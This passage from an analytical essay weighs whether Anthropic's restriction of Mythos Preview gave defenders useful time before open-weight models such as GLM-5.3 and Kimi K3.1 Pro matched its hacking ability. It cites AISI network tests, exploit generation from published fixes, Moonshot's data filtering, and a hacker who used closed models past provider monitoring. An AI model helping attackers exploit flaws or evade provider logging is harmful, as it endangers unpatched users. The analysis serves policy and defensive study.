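In October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, described the events at the end of the month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The disclosures included a flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code, and another called PHP2Shell. Emergency responders were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions.

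The wave of disclosures doesn't prove that the delay had failed, because a disclosure is a report of a flaw and not an attack. Disclosures would surge if defenders were finally working through a backlog, and Lambert thought the strain on responders looked like the system working. They would also surge if defenders were rushing to fix flaws that attackers had started using. The reported hacks are a worse sign, but cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before Mythos.

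The same month, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for Firefox flaws to write working exploits before Mozilla had shipped the fixes to users. Similar attempts against Chrome failed.

Firefox ships updates every week, which is faster than most software. If a week is too long to wait for a fix, people who take months to install an update are in a much worse position. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and with a model like GLM-5.3 they no longer need much skill to exploit it. Once GLM-5.3 was available, some of the fixes from Glasswing may therefore have increased the danger for people who never update.

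Anthropic's May update counts patches, not the computers that have installed them, so it is hard to say how much protection the months between April and late August gave. A browser that updates itself may protect most of its users within days, while software inside a router or a hospital machine may keep a flaw for years after a fix exists.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing training data

Moonshot took a different approach from Z.ai. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had deliberately made the model worse at attacking computers, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which erased about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3.

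So an open-weight developer can lengthen the lag, but Moonshot didn't lengthen it by much. The company launched the two models 100 days apart. If scores rose at a steady rate, the sixth that it gave up would represent a little over two weeks of progress, but they don't, so this is only a rough estimate. Z.ai's two-week hold added about as much time. Removing more material might delay the ability for longer, but it could also make the model worse at ordinary programming. And because the weights are public, someone else can train the model on hacking material again, though training a model this large would be expensive.

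Even with the cut, K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks in AISI's December tests. These networks had stronger defenses than the ones AISI used earlier in the year. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them as a small company's network with real-time antivirus on every machine and its weaker login methods switched off. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

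AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and the model still refused nothing. Ordinary customers can't get Mythos 5 without its safeguards, so someone who wanted to break into a network in December would probably have had more success with K3.1 Pro than with anything Anthropic sold to the public. Moonshot's filtering had removed some of K3.1 Pro's skill, but anyone who could afford to run the model could use the rest.

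The comparisons from June to December use four different sets of closed models:

| Open-weight model | Source of the comparison | Closed models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | Axios | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar ability as an agent |
| GLM-5.3, August | Z.ai | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead on CyberGym, behind on ExploitBench |
| GLM-5.3, September | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Also strong at building complete exploits |
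| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Comparable on three simulated networks |

Only Anthropic's comparison uses Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April. By AISI's result, open models took 148 days to catch up on this kind of attack, from the release of Mythos 5 on June 9 to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. Those weights came 211 days after the Glasswing announcement, but they matched Mythos 5, which is slightly better than Mythos Preview. An open equivalent of Mythos Preview therefore probably arrived between late August and early November, depending on the skill, which gave defenders about four and a half to seven months.

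### Whether the delay was worth having

By June, Uren had decided that restriction was pointless, calling it "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models away from bad actors. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren wanted governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a Mythos 5-level model on a desktop computer, which would mean putting less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and company systems.

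Events have mostly supported the forecast. Within five months of Mythos 5's release, an open-weight model matched it on some tests, though that model is far too large to run on a desktop computer. Anthropic never claimed it could keep the ability from others permanently, so the disagreement is over whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile. Uren's own remedy suggests that it is, because securing thousands of organizations takes time.

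In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argued that attackers hesitated to use closed models because they would leave a record. A provider logs every request, so if an attacker is discovered later, the provider may learn his methods and targets from the logs. But an attacker can run GLM-5.2, an open model, on eight high-end Nvidia chips in a warehouse, where no provider sees the requests. Saxe expected criminals to set up a market in hosting such models. Meanwhile, defenders couldn't get Mythos, which runs on servers where Anthropic watches for misuse. Saxe wanted defenders and the companies that make their tools to have the best models, even if some attackers got access too.

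The hacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2 used closed models for months, and the providers flagged only ten violations. This suggests that Saxe overestimates how much logging deters people, though careful criminals may worry about logs more than this hacker did. Saxe's point about defenders is stronger, because organizations outside Glasswing got little from Mythos Preview except a warning. Anthropic has since moved partway toward Saxe's position on defenders. After the expansion in June, it opened three levels of access in October for security professionals who qualify, with fewer blocks on hacking work.

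Broader access would not have removed the main bottleneck in open-source software, though, because maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle in May. Giving the model to another thousand organizations would have produced more reports and helped most where organizations could fix their own code.

Lambert's view is harder to classify because it changed. In April, in Interconnects, he opposed limits on open-weight models but called the delay before they catch up with closed models "a total blessing". He also asked how much people could fix with months of private access to Mythos, and what would never get fixed. By early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more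 or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger.

After the October disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead for the software industry. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work very hard, which had happened, and public infrastructure no longer working, which so far had not.

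Anthropic values the delay as time to make repairs with the restricted model itself, while AISI values it as "advance notice" of what people will soon be able to do without a closed developer's protections. Advance notice doesn't depend on a program like Glasswing, and it continues as closed models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. If the lag for hacking stays at four to seven months, defenders should expect an open-weight model to beat that network in the first half of 2027.

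The evidence best fits a modest version of AISI's and Anthropic's view. Defenders fixed a lot of important software before GLM-5.3 arrived, but much of the rest was still unpatched.

### What the case cannot show

Nobody could observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. Lambert's argument relies on how calm things seemed after the release of GLM-5.3, but by then Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws and other companies had fixed many of theirs. All those flaws would still have been in the software if Mythos had been released openly in April.

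The calm may also have been misleading. The hacker who broke into 14 companies went undiscovered for about four months, so a campaign that began the day GLM-5.3's weights came out could easily still have been unknown in early October. Someone misusing the model privately would have been even harder to notice.

Anthropic can't use the calm as proof that Glasswing worked either, because attackers may have been slow to adopt new models. GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview, and it had been on general sale since late April without causing a catastrophe. But it had safeguards, so its record shows only what might have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as a closed model with similar safeguards.

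An open release would also have helped defenders outside Glasswing, who could have started searching their own code in April and might have prevented some attacks. But finding flaws was already easier than fixing them that spring, so the extra searching would probably have helped defenders less than the new ability to build exploits would have helped attackers. This might not hold for organizations with plenty of money and programmers free to make the fixes.

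The effect of the restriction is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else Anthropic did at the same time. The company warned the industry, paid for searches and drew enormous attention to software security. It could have done all of that with Opus models while keeping Mythos Preview to itself, and some of the same repairs would have followed.

Researchers could settle part of the question by running GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the versions of Firefox and other programs in use in early April, before the repairs, and counting how many of the flaws found through Glasswing these models find and exploit. If the models find most of them, the repairs closed off attacks that anyone with the weights could now carry out. If they find only a few, open-weight models will probably discover different flaws, and defenders got less from the delay than the number of repairs suggests.
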